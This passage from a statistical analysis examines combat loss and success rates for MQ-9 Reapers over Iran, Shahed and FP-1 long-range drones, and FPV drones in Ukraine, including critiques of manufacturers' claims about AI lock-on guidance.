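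The Air Force's inventory is less decisive evidence. It fell from 165 Reapers before the war to about 135 in May, a drop of about 30, which is close to the press counts for that month. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028* gives 182 for October 2025, which makes the drop about 47. The Air Force was also retiring Reapers, so neither drop is a direct count of losses.

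### Shot down, cut off or hit on the ground

No public source breaks down the 45 losses by cause. A fourth official told the Post that some Reapers crashed after their communications link failed, without saying how many. TechRadar's *45 MQ-9 Reaper drones have been destroyed in the Iran war* reports that Iranian strikes destroyed some on the ground at US bases.

If the July estimate is right that Iran had already downed about 30 Reapers, at most about 15 of the 45 losses in the August total, or a third, had another cause. The number could be much smaller, because Iran may have shot down more Reapers between the two reports. It could also be larger if the July official counted some lost-link crashes as shootdowns.

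A hostile loss rate per flight hour should include shootdowns but not aircraft hit on the ground, because a parked Reaper is at risk even if it never flies. For ground losses, the better measure of exposure is days spent at a base within range of Iranian missiles. These losses are also not independent, since one strike can destroy several parked aircraft.

Lost-link crashes are the hardest to classify as accidents or combat losses, because no source reports whether Iran jammed the signal. Even crashes with an ordinary cause might be missing from the accident tables, because commanders had knowingly sent the drones into danger. A drone that loses its link should normally regain the signal or follow its programmed route, so a crash suggests a further problem. The official didn't say whether this was jammed navigation, damage, too little fuel or something else.

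### A loss rate without flight hours

To get an hourly loss rate for Iran, we have to assume the exposure. At its 2021 pace, the whole fleet would have flown about 31,000 hours in 40 days. With 24 losses, the rate is

24 / 31,000 = 77 per 100,000 hours,

or 48 times the accident rate of 1.6. That is one Reaper for every 1,300 flight hours, compared with one for every 62,000 in the accident record. The exact 95% interval for 24 events runs from 50 to 115 per 100,000 hours, but it takes the 31,000 hours as known. The assumed hours matter much more, as the table shows. Its last column supposes that enemy action against Reapers in flight caused only half of the 24 losses.

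| Assumed flying against Iran in 40 days | Hours | Losses per 100,000 hours | Multiple of accident rate | Multiple with 12 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 165 Air Force Reapers in the air day and night | 158,400 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Whole fleet at its 2021 pace | 31,000 | 77 | 48 | 24 |
| Half of those hours | 15,500 | 155 | 96 | 48 |
| A fifth | 6,200 | 387 | 240 | 120 |
| A tenth | 3,100 | 774 | 480 | 240 |

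The top row is impossible, because aircraft need fuel, repairs and crews. The true exposure must have been lower, so the loss rate in that row is a minimum. The estimate of 48 is probably too low as well, because the Air Force also flew Reapers elsewhere and had fewer of them than in 2021, although it may have flown each remaining one more.

The count of 24 losses is from mid-May, so it may also include losses after the ceasefire. Spreading it over the 74 days to 12 May gives 42 losses per 100,000 hours at the 2021 pace, or 26 times the accident rate. Even with all the generous assumptions combined, with every Reaper in the air for all 74 days and only 12 lost to the enemy, the loss rate is 2.5 times the accident rate. The finding that Iran made flying a Reaper several times more dangerous is therefore secure. About fifty times the accident rate is a reasonable central guess, but it could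 easily be wrong by a factor of five.

If Reapers kept flying at their 2021 pace, the 45 losses in the 167 days to 13 August work out at 35 per 100,000 flight hours, less than half the rate for the first 40 days. Fighting slowed after the ceasefire, so the rate could have fallen even if Reapers were no better at surviving Iranian fire. The smaller fleet may also have flown less, in which case the rate for the 167 days was higher than 35.

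A Reaper can fly for more than 24 hours, so its loss rate per flight is much higher than its rate per hour. If its flights averaged 20 hours, 77 losses per 100,000 hours would be 1.5% per flight. If only a tenth of the fleet's hours were flown against Iran, the loss rate on those flights would be 15%, slightly above the rate for the most-used Lightning Bug model over North Vietnam.

None of these multiples applies to enemy action in general. The accident rate comes largely from wars in which opponents could rarely reach a Reaper, and Air Force Times (2026) describes the aircraft as built for such uncontested skies. For the Houthi campaign in the spring of 2025, the same whole-fleet calculation gave a loss rate six times the accident rate, compared with 48 times for Iran. Both calculations use the same assumed pace, but the share of the fleet within range surely differed, so even the ratio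 between the two campaigns is uncertain.

### Losses and useful missions

A high loss rate doesn't mean that most missions failed, since a Reaper that crashes on the way home may already have done part of its job, such as finding a missile launcher. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, called the Reaper perhaps the war's "most valuable player". A spokesman for General Atomics, its manufacturer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that predictions that it would be ineffective in heavily defended airspace had been "simply wrong". Neither is a neutral judge, because General Atomics sells the aircraft and Wilsbach was asking Congress to fund his service.

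Wilsbach told Congress that Reapers had made many strikes, according to the EurAsian Times, but he gave no number. The Air Force also hasn't published how many missions it planned or how many aircraft returned without finding their targets, so we can't calculate a failure rate per mission.

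## Long-range attack drones between Russia and Ukraine

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to a distant target and explodes on it. Russia has sent the Shahed, an Iranian design it now builds as the Geran, against Ukrainian cities since autumn 2022. Ukraine has used its own FP-1 against Russia since late 2024. Like the V-1, these drones fly only once, so their loss rate per sortie would always be 100%, and the useful measure is the share that reaches a target. For both drones, that share changed several-fold within two years because each side kept adapting to the other.

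### From a fixed route to a live camera

According to StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* (2026), a Shahed weighs about 200 kg, carries a 50 kg warhead and flies at about 180 km/h. The crew loads a route before launch, and the drone follows it using satellite navigation. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, the drone uses inertial sensors instead, which estimate its position from its own movements but are less accurate.

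The basic Shahed has no control link, so nobody can intervene after launch, but some later versions have one. *HESA Shahed 136*, an encyclopedia article, reports that wreckage from December 2023 contained SIM cards and mobile-phone modems. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) found that a growing share of the drones carried video cameras and radio modems, which let an operator change the route in flight or dodge an interceptor. The published totals combine drones with and without a link, so they don't show how many were saved by an operator.

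The FP-1 is a propeller-driven drone for striking targets more than 1,000 km away. *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (Trimble, 2026) mentions no control link.

### What Ukraine's air force counts

Ukraine's air force reports the results of each night's attack the next morning. Ukrinform's *Air defense forces intercept 106 out of 136 Russian drones* is a typical report from 20 November 2025. Russia launched 136 drones, about 80 of them Shaheds. The defences shot down or "suppressed" 106, meaning they stopped them with gunfire, missiles, interceptors or jamming. Another 29 drones hit 16 locations, and several were still in the air.

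That report supports three success rates. Of all the drones launched, 21% hit something. If none of the hits came from decoys, 36% of the Shaheds hit something. Dividing the number of locations hit by the number of drones launched gives 12%. Even a recorded hit may not be on the intended target, because the air force can't know where every drone was going.

Reports from early 2025 listed drones that vanished, or were "lost", as a separate group. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) used these reports and other public sources to count 7,974 launches between 1 March and 12 May. Of these drones, 999 hit their targets (12.5%), the defences shot down at least 4,188 (53%), and 2,785 were lost (35%). Jamming probably accounts for many of the lost drones, but some may have broken down or run out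 of fuel. Counting the lost drones as defensive successes raises the defence's success rate from 53% to 87% but leaves the attacker's at 12.5%.

The institute's average also hides a rise. In the first 12 days of May, 243 of 1,354 drones hit, or 18%.

### What decoys do to the figures

Russia launches cheap decoys, such as the Gerbera and the Parodiya, among the Shaheds to draw fire. As with the Lightning Bug's decoys, counting them as failures makes the Shahed look less effective than it is. In December 2025, 886 of 5,131 drones hit (17%), but only 3,065 of them were strike drones. If every hit came from a strike drone, the rate was

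886 / 3,065 = 29%.

That is an upper limit, because some decoys carry small warheads. The air force has published the number of strike drones only since September 2025. For earlier months, Anokhin assumed that 59% of the drones were strike drones, so his strike-drone rates for those months add no new information about the trend.

Counting decoys also raises the share of drones reported as stopped. For October 2026, the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds were destroyed, or 75%. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) includes decoys and reports 7,143 Shaheds and decoys intercepted. An air force spokesman said Russia had launched over 4,000 jet-powered and over 4,700 conventional drones, according to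 Channel 24's *У Повітряних силах вразили цифрою запущених Росією дронів і ракет упродовж жовтня* (2026). With decoys included, the defences stopped about 82%.

### From 3% to 18%, and back again

No single measure covers the whole period. Anokhin gives recorded hits for 2025. For 2026, the share of drones that the defences did not bring down is better documented, but it includes drones that missed. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, gives both measures for some months, though his hit figures count locations. The remaining 2026 figures come from United24 Media's *Russia launches record number of drones at Ukraine in April* (2026), the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) for June, and Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) for November. All launch figures include decoys.

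| Period | Launched | Hit | Not brought down |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 10,731 | 5.3% | – |
| April–June 2025 | 11,863 | 15.6% | – |
| July–September 2025 | 16,068 | 13.3% | – |
| October–December 2025 | 15,876 | 17.0% | about 20% (October) |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | – | 9.9% |
| October 2026 | about 8,700 | – | about 18% |
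| November 2026, nights only | 6,421 | – | 17.7% |

Welsch concludes that the drones became less accurate, because the number of locations hit fell faster than the number of drones getting through. Part of the drop in locations hit could come from more drones striking the same place, so the hit rate for 2026 may be too low.

There is much less data on the FP-1. Iryna Terekh, the chief executive of its maker, Fire Point, said in June 2026 that its success rate had fallen from about 70% at first to 10%. She mentioned early signs of improvement but gave no figure.

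### Measures and countermeasures

The Shahed's hit rate tripled in spring 2025 after Russia changed how it used the drone. Euromaidan Press' *FT: Russia triples drone strike success* (2025), citing the Financial Times, says that the drones began to fly above the reach of truck-mounted machine guns and that Russia concentrated each attack on one or two cities. Anokhin also attributes the increase to the cameras and modems, to better antennas with 16 elements that can cancel out a jamming signal by its direction, and to targets closer to the front, which shorten the flight.

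Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that ram Shaheds or explode beside them. Texty's *A war of drones* (2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% between February and March 2026. In May, Ukraine's defences stopped 91.5% of all drones, which Welsch calls the best result since February 2025.

Russia then switched to jet-powered Shaheds, which are too fast for most of those interceptors. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and more than 4,000 in October. That month the defences stopped 66% of the jets and 89% of the conventional Shaheds. More drones reached Kyiv as a result. Rannou (2026), in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv*, reports more than 630 over the city between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as a year earlier. The defences then improved again, intercepting 77% of the jets in the week of 22–28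 November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

Trimble describes a similar process for the FP-1, with the roles reversed. The drone apparently surprised Russia's air defences, which then adapted. Harder missions could also explain some of the fall, as with the Lightning Bug, if Ukraine moved on to more distant or better-defended targets. Re: Russia's *A War of Attrition in The Skies* estimated in April 2026 that Russia had probably lost at least 1,300 air-defence systems since the invasion began, which should make its territory easier to attack, but Terekh gave the 10% figure two months later.

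Analysts disagree about whether larger attacks help each drone get through. Yasir Atalan, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Financial Times that massed launches saturate the defences and raise the hit rate. But on 26–27 December 2025 only 25 of 519 drones hit (4.8%), while some attacks with 100 to 200 drones had hit rates of 40–50%. Decoys are more common in large attacks, but they explain only part of the difference, because just 8% of that night's strike drones hit. Drones in large attacks also tend to fly deeper into Ukraine. Large attacks may still be worthwhile for Russia if they exhaust the defences before its missiles arrive.

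### A forecast from the first months

In January and February 2025, 192 of 6,533 drones hit, or 2.9%, with a narrow 95% interval of 2.5% to 3.4%. A forecast for May based on that rate would have been 118 hits from the 4,003 drones launched, or between about 90 and 145 allowing for chance, but there were 714. From April to December, the same rate would have given about 1,290 hits, but there were 6,694.

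A forecast for the FP-1 would have overestimated how many drones reached their targets. A planner who expected 70% to arrive and wanted ten arrivals would have launched about 15 drones. At an arrival rate of 10%, only one or two of those would have arrived, and ten arrivals would have required about 100 launches.

A forecast made in May 2026 would have failed for a different reason, which is that Russia changed the types of drone it launched. At the forecast rate of 8.5%, about 740 of October's 8,700 drones would have got past the defences, but roughly 1,560 did. Well over four-fifths of those were jet-powered drones, which had been a negligible part of the May record. The forecast would still have held for conventional drones and decoys, about 95% of which the defences stopped.

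### Estimating a rate that moves

The simplest remedy is to use only the latest data. The estimate then responds quickly to change but rests on fewer cases. With about 5,000 launches a month, chance alone moves the Shahed's monthly hit rate by only about half a percentage point, so using a single month of data loses little precision. The same approach would be useless for the 11 Patriot engagements of 2003.

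Discounting keeps the old data but gives them less weight. If h is the number of hits in a month, n the number of launches and a the month's age, the estimate is

p = Σ(d^a × h) / Σ(d^a × n),

where d is a number between 0 and 1. With d = 0.5, last month counts half as much as this month, and the month before that a quarter as much.

Applying these methods to Anokhin's monthly totals shows how well each would have forecast the next month's hit rate. Errors are in percentage points.

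| Data used for the forecast | Error for April 2025 | Average error, April–December |
|---|---|---|
| All months since January, equally weighted | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| Last three months | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Last month only | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| All months, discounted with d = 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.6 |

Giving more weight to recent months reduced the average error by about a quarter to a third. Nine forecasts are too few to rank the three better methods, and all of them had errors several times larger than chance alone would produce.

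Change-point detection looks for the moment when the rate shifted, so that the analyst can discard everything before it. For k hits in n launches, the fit of a single constant rate is

L(k, n) = k × ln(k/n) + (n − k) × ln(1 − k/n).

The method divides the record at each possible date and calculates how much better two rates fit than one:

score = 2 × [L(before) + L(after) − L(whole record)].

For the 2025 totals, the score for a change in the hit rate is highest when the data are divided after February, at 934, compared with 890 after March and 629 after April. The best estimate is therefore that the new rate began in March, with 2.9% of drones hitting before the change and 14.7% afterwards. If launches were independent, a score much above 10 would be rare by chance. The method simplifies the change to a single step, although March's rate of 9% lay between the old and new levels.

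All three methods work only after the new rate appears in the data, so none could have predicted the jet-powered Shahed in May 2026 from a record with hardly any jets. A warning had to come from other sources, such as intelligence on Russian factories or wreckage from early versions. Euromaidan Press reported possible use of a jet-powered Geran-3 against Kyiv in July 2025, a year before the mass launches. Texty says Ukraine's political and military leaders still failed to anticipate the switch.

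### One salvo, one fate

Drones in the same salvo often succeed or fail together because they meet the same defences. Re: Russia reports that a single site in the Oryol region can launch more than a hundred drones in one wave. If an interceptor unit is out of position, many can get through at once.

Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, D. If m is the number of drones in each salvo and ρ measures how closely their outcomes are linked, then

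D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, and effective sample size = n/D.

If the outcomes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and every drone counts as a separate trial. If they always share the same outcome, ρ is 1 and the whole salvo counts as one.

A rough estimate of D comes from figures for three nights in November 2026, published in UA.News' *Air Defense Forces Shot Down 161 Russian Drones Overnight* (2026) and *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026).

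| Night ending | Launched | Not brought down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November | 148 | 31 | 21% |
| 22 November | 186 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 November | 140 | 39 | 28% |
| Total | 474 | 95 | 20% |

If each drone had an independent 20% chance of getting past the defences, the nightly shares would be closer together. To measure the excess, take each night's difference from the expected number, square it and divide by n × p × (1 − p). The three results add up to 10.5. Independent drones would give about 2, one less than the number of nights, so

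D = 10.5 / 2 = 5.2.

The 474 drones therefore provide about as much information as 91 independent ones would, which widens the usual 95% interval from 16–24% to 12–28%.

With m at about 158, this D implies that ρ is about 0.027. Even a correlation this weak matters in a large salvo. For the 519 drones of 26–27 December 2025, D would be about 15, so the attack would count as roughly 35 independent attempts. For November 2026, when Russia launched an average of 214 drones a night, the interval around 17.7% would widen from about ±0.9 to ±2.4 percentage points.

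Three nights are too few to estimate D precisely. By the same statistics, its true value could be as low as 1.4 or as high as 200. Some of the variation also comes from the changing share of jets, which made up 66% of the drones on the last night and 39% on the night of 21–22 November. But shared fate can't explain the jump in spring 2025, because the change-point score would still be about 19 even if D were 50.

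### Who reports, and why

Ukraine has reason to overstate its interceptions to reassure the public and show that its defences work, but not by too much, because it is also asking its partners for more interceptors. Residents can see many of the hits on cities, which makes them harder for the air force to hide than damage to military sites. Claims that jamming suppressed a drone are the hardest to check, because there may be no witnesses when a drone disappears over farmland.

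The general trend has some support from the Russian side. Welsch cites a Kremlin-affiliated military blogger who, in May 2026, attributed Russia's growing use of Shaheds at the front to the declining success of long-range strikes. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* puts the hit rate at 15–20%, close to Anokhin's figures, but this is weaker confirmation because both depend heavily on what Ukraine publishes. Compilers also make mistakes. For example, Owl Insight lists at least 159 Russian missiles launched in November 2026 but at least 194 shot down.

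Russia's figures are not enough to calculate a success rate for Ukrainian drones. Its defence ministry claimed 15,848 Ukrainian drones destroyed in November 2026, but it publishes no count of hits, and Ukraine does not publish its launches. If the claim were accurate and 10% of the drones got through, Ukraine would have launched about 17,600 and about 1,760 would have arrived. If the ministry had reported twice the true number of shootdowns, the same 1,760 arrivals would mean a success rate of 18%.

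Outside evidence shows that a good number of drones got through. For the night when Russia claimed 1,017 shootdowns, Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims over 1,000 Ukrainian drones downed in one night* relays Telegram reports of fires at a chemical plant in Tolyatti and two other places, though the newspaper could not confirm them. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that the attacks recorded that month affected around 60% of Russia's oil refining capacity. Neither gives the number of drones that failed, which an attacker has little reason to publish.

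Fire Point's admission of a 10% success rate is more believable than its earlier figure of 70%, because manufacturers usually want their products to look effective. Its claim of a recovery is favourable to the company and unsupported by numbers. Terekh also did not say how many launches the 70% was based on, or whether success meant reaching the target area or damaging the target. If 7 of 10 flights succeeded, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 35% to 93%, and if 70 of 100 did, it would be 60% to 79%. The fall to 10% is probably real in either case, but its size depends on an early record that Fire Point has not published.

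## Small attack drones at the front in Ukraine

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft with four propellers, steered by a pilot who watches live video from its camera through goggles. Russia and Ukraine build them by the million. Most are meant to fly into a target and explode, so, as with the Shahed, the useful measure is the share that hits. The basic FPV has little autonomy because a pilot controls it all the way, but some newer versions steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. Since both kinds fly on the same front, comparing their records might show whether more autonomy means fewer failures, but the public evidence comes mostly from interviews and manufacturers.

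### How the drones reach a target

Jajcay spent six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone team in the Donbas and describes the basic drone in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). It measures 7 to 12 inches (18 to 30 cm) along each side and carries up to 1.5 kg of explosive. It has no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot navigates by knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken instructions. The pilot may be 10 km away. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal, especially when the drone flies low, and jammers can overpower it.

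Some drones avoid radio by unrolling a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable is immune to jamming, but it can snag on obstacles and may tangle if the drone circles its target.

Others carry a small computer that takes over near the target. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) describes how this works, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. In one maker's system, one algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone, so the attack can continue after the radio link fails. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and a drone that locks on from farther away can fly through that zone.

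The software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). A person still normally picks the target, though DroneXL (2026) reports that one company is testing drones that choose targets from a stored database within a set zone.

### Six months in one unit

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's sorties. He counted a success only if the drone reached the intended target, hit it and exploded.

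| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Stopped by enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target without exploding | about 10% |
| Failed through interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Failed through friendly jamming | about 3% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

The last row is 100% minus the other rows. It has to cover dead batteries, crashes into trees and power lines, and misses. The figure looks low, since Jajcay says even experienced pilots routinely miss. If some of his categories overlap, the actual remainder is larger.

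The log covers only drones that took off. About a quarter had a fault that prevented take-off, usually in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The team also declined requests when weather, technical problems or interference made a hit impossible. Counting those requests lowers the success rate from 43% to 20–30%, which implies that the team flew between 47% and 70% of the missions its commanders requested.

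The same log therefore supports several success rates.

| Successes divided by | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a strike | 20–30% | How often does a commander who asks for a strike get one? |
| Drones supplied | about 32% | How many drones must the army buy for each hit? |
| Sorties flown | 43% | How likely is a drone to succeed once it takes off? |
| Sorties that enemy jamming did not stop | 62% | How well might the drone do where no enemy jams it? |
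| Sorties that reached the target | 81% | How reliable is the warhead? |

The 32% is 43% of the three-quarters of drones that could fly, and leaves out any that crews repaired. A software update sometimes fixed the fault, so the true figure is a little higher. The 62% is 43/(100 − 31), which is correct only if the jammed drones would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest.

Even the rate per request leaves out the times when a commander needed a strike but did not request one. In winter it is dark for 14 hours a day, and few of these drones have cameras that work at night, so a commander may not bother to ask.

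Dividing by sorties flown also gives teams a higher success rate if they decline jammed missions. Suppose two teams each receive 100 requests, 40 of them where jammers are active, and drones succeed 60% of the time without jamming and 5% of the time under it. A team that flies every mission gets 38 hits and reports 38%. A team that declines the 40 jammed missions gets 36 hits and reports 60%. The second team has saved 40 drones, but its drones are no better and it has hit fewer targets. Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the 31%.

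Most of the team's targets had already been struck by another weapon, usually a mortar or a munition dropped from a reusable drone. Damaged targets are probably less likely to move, so 43% may overstate the chance of hitting an undamaged one. The team succeeded at something only an FPV could do in fewer than 10% of its missions.

At $500 a sortie, each hit cost about $1,160. Jajcay puts the cost of a mortar shell at under $100, so a mortar would be cheaper if it needed 11 shells or fewer to do the same job. The comparison would need a hit rate for mortars, which he doesn't give.

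### From 20% to almost 100%

Robert Brovdi, then commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that 20–40% of FPV drones succeed in both armies, according to Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. He counted a drone as successful only if it struck its target and the impact was recorded. His regiment devised this method without orders from above, so other units' success rates may not be comparable.

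Pilot skill explains much of the spread in success rates. A trainer with Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, told C4ISRNET (2025) that the best pilots succeed on 70–80% of missions and mid-range pilots on 40–50%, while new pilots can drop to 20%. Front-line operators gave CSIS lower figures of 10–15% for most missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots.

Success rates also depend on tactics and targets. In *SOF strike UAV company commander Dzhokhar*, a special-forces company that uses "sleeper" drones to wait for vehicles on supply routes claims a success rate of almost 100%. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites data from Ukrainian special operators showing that disabling a heavily modified armoured vehicle takes 10 to 15 FPVs on average. That is a success rate of only 7–10% per drone, but for a harder task. At Jajcay's 43%,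 10 to 15 drones would score four to six hits, so a unit with a respectable hit rate could still need a dozen drones per vehicle.

Over 100 days in 2025, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch by then led by Brovdi, reported 76,859 verified targets destroyed or neutralized, according to Aeronaut. Dividing by its 197,710 strike missions gives 39%, and dividing by all 402,832 sorties, including reconnaissance, gives 19%. Neither is an FPV success rate, because these national totals cover every type of drone, so they can't replace the unit records.

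Mixing drone types can also produce a misleadingly high hit rate. Euromaidan Press reports that in January 2026 the same force used 37,054 FPVs and hit an average of 896 targets a day. That is 75 targets per 100 FPVs, but night bombers and other drones made some of the hits.

The reporting system has its own bias towards hits. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* that units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them for drones and other equipment. Verification makes it harder to invent a hit, but units still have a reason to document every hit and to prefer targets they can easily film, and they get no comparable reward for recording a miss.

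### Why one unit says little about the next

Jajcay doesn't give the number of sorties in his log. If there were 100, the exact 95% interval around 43% would run from 33% to 53%, and with 500 it would run from 39% to 47%. Either interval would apply only to his team, with its particular pilots, its suppliers and the jammers it faced. A commander of new pilots who planned on 43 hits from 100 sorties might get 20. Another thousand sorties by Jajcay's team would not reduce that error, whereas a few dozen from each of many teams would at least show how much teams differ.

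*Modeling the Lethality* allows for such differences with a beta-binomial distribution, which draws a success rate from a range of possible ones and then draws the outcomes, instead of using one fixed rate as the binomial model does. The paper assumes an average success rate of 19% for FPVs attacking armoured vehicles protected by a strong opponent, counting a disabled vehicle as a success. In the worst tenth of cases, the rate is 14% or lower. If the rate were fixed at 19%, the worst tenth of 1,000-drone campaigns would fall below about 17% by chance alone.

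To disable 450 vehicles, a planner would need to order about 2,400 drones at the average rate and about 3,200 at 14%. The rates are the model's assumptions, based on interviews and combat footage, and they describe a whole campaign. A single unit could differ from the average by much more, as the trainer's figures suggest.

### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

The most widely repeated claim about autonomy in these drones is that autonomous navigation raises their success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The claim appears in a report by Bondar, who cites agreement among "multiple interviewees" from Ukrainian military organizations and companies but gives no count of sorties or list of targets. Bondar also writes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point on the target.

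The report's figures don't quite fit together. It calls the gain three- to fourfold, but a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to 8-fold gain. The gain would be only 1.4- to 2.7-fold over the 30–50% it gives for highly skilled pilots. The report adds that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This is the same claim in another form, since a 75% success rate means 1.3 drones per hit and a 12% rate means about eight.

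*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) repeats the CSIS figures as the rate at which drones reach their target. By that standard, Jajcay's unguided drones succeeded 53% of the time, because drones that reached the target but failed to explode also count as successes.

Most of the other high figures come from people selling the technology:

- Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module, cites preliminary results from one brigade in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Its hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. Bondar also interviewed him for the CSIS report, so the two claims may not be independent.
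- All of the first 10 launches with that module hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde. Even if those launches were typical of combat, the 95% lower bound on the success rate would be 74%.
- A sales pamphlet for another guided drone, the Bumblebee, claims direct hits more than 70% of the time, DroneXL reports.
- The drone maker Vyriy and The Fourth Law claim two to four times as many hits for a drone with the module. Defence Matters notes that no independent test data are public.

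Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* relays a high estimate from a Russian technical channel, that Ukraine's Hornet drone succeeds more than 80% of the time. The channel has no sales motive to inflate the figure, but it can't see the Hornets that fail far from Russian positions. The Hornet also has a longer range than an FPV and attacks supply convoys, so its success rate would not apply to FPVs at the front.

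### Reports from users

Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of a Forbes article, quotes the commander of Typhoon describing his unit's early tests of lock-on as "quite inconclusive". The software could hold only targets that stood out clearly from the background. He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could match the claimed 80%, which agrees with the Typhoon trainer's range for the best pilots. He saw more promise in using lock-on against cars, motorcycles and small groups on roads.

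Neither side was using AI drones at scale in June 2025, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to lock on, the drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognize a target at 500 metres. Guidance can also introduce new errors. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

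Some pilots are sure that lock-on guidance helps. One told Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 km away without it. His account is good evidence that lock-on can save an attack, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

By 2026 guided drones were much more common. DroneXL reported in April that more than 50 Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's systems. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) responds to Jajcay, arguing that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated him. The free part of the article gives no hit rate. In August, Steckler still considered most FPVs only as effective as their pilots.

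The 2026 figures are too rough to show how much difference guidance makes. *Modeling the Lethality* gives 20–50% as the typical range of success rates in Ukrainian reports. If unguided drones succeeded 15% of the time and guided ones 75%, the overall rate would fall in that range with anywhere from 8% to 58% of drones guided. The range would also be unsurprising if guidance made little difference and pilots varied as much as the trainer says.

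DroneXL also cites a New York Times estimate that jamming brings down about 90% of Ukrainian FPVs before they reach a target. That can't be true of all FPVs if Brovdi's 20–40% is right, and it is almost three times Jajcay's 31%. The estimate may describe unguided drones in heavily jammed sectors. A company that compared its guided drones with that group would report a very large improvement.

### What guidance could have saved

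Jajcay's log gives a rough idea of how much a guidance module could have helped his team. The module could not have made a faulty warhead explode, and it could have defeated jamming only after the pilot had found a target and locked on.

| Assumed effect of guidance | Success per sortie |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Saves half of the drones lost to enemy jamming | 53% |
| Saves all of the drones lost to enemy jamming | 62% |
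| Brings every drone to its target | 81% |

The middle rows assume that the rescued drones would have hit and exploded as often as the unjammed ones, 62% of the time. To reach 80%, nearly every drone would have had to arrive. A claim of 80% is hard to believe for this team unless its warheads also improved or success meant only reaching the target. Guidance could have helped much more for a team that started at 15% because of heavy jamming near its targets.

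Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming, but their cables add other causes of failure. Artillery, other Ukrainian drones, roads and power lines can all cut the cable. Typhoon's trainer thought a success rate of 40–50% was about the best these drones could achieve, well below his 70–80% for the best radio pilots, though his estimates don't come from matched missions.

A much smaller gain than the makers claim could still justify buying the module. DroneXL, citing the company's figures, reports that it adds 10–20% to a drone's cost. At 20%, a team with Jajcay's 43% hit rate would pay less per hit if guidance raised that rate above 52%. Saving half of the drones lost to enemy jamming would be just enough.

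### What a fair comparison needs

Guided and unguided drones can differ in their crews, targets and cameras as well as in guidance. Experienced crews may get the new equipment first and use it on the targets that suit it, such as vehicles on open roads. Installing the software can mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, which may help the pilot even before lock-on. The Typhoon commander found targets harder to acquire in summer, so the season of a trial affects its results. The makers often report the results themselves.

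Pilot skill alone could produce most of the claimed gain. Suppose experienced pilots hit their targets 75% of the time and new pilots 20%, with or without the module. If experienced pilots fly 10% of the unguided sorties and 90% of the guided ones, the success rate would be 26% for unguided sorties and 70% for guided ones.

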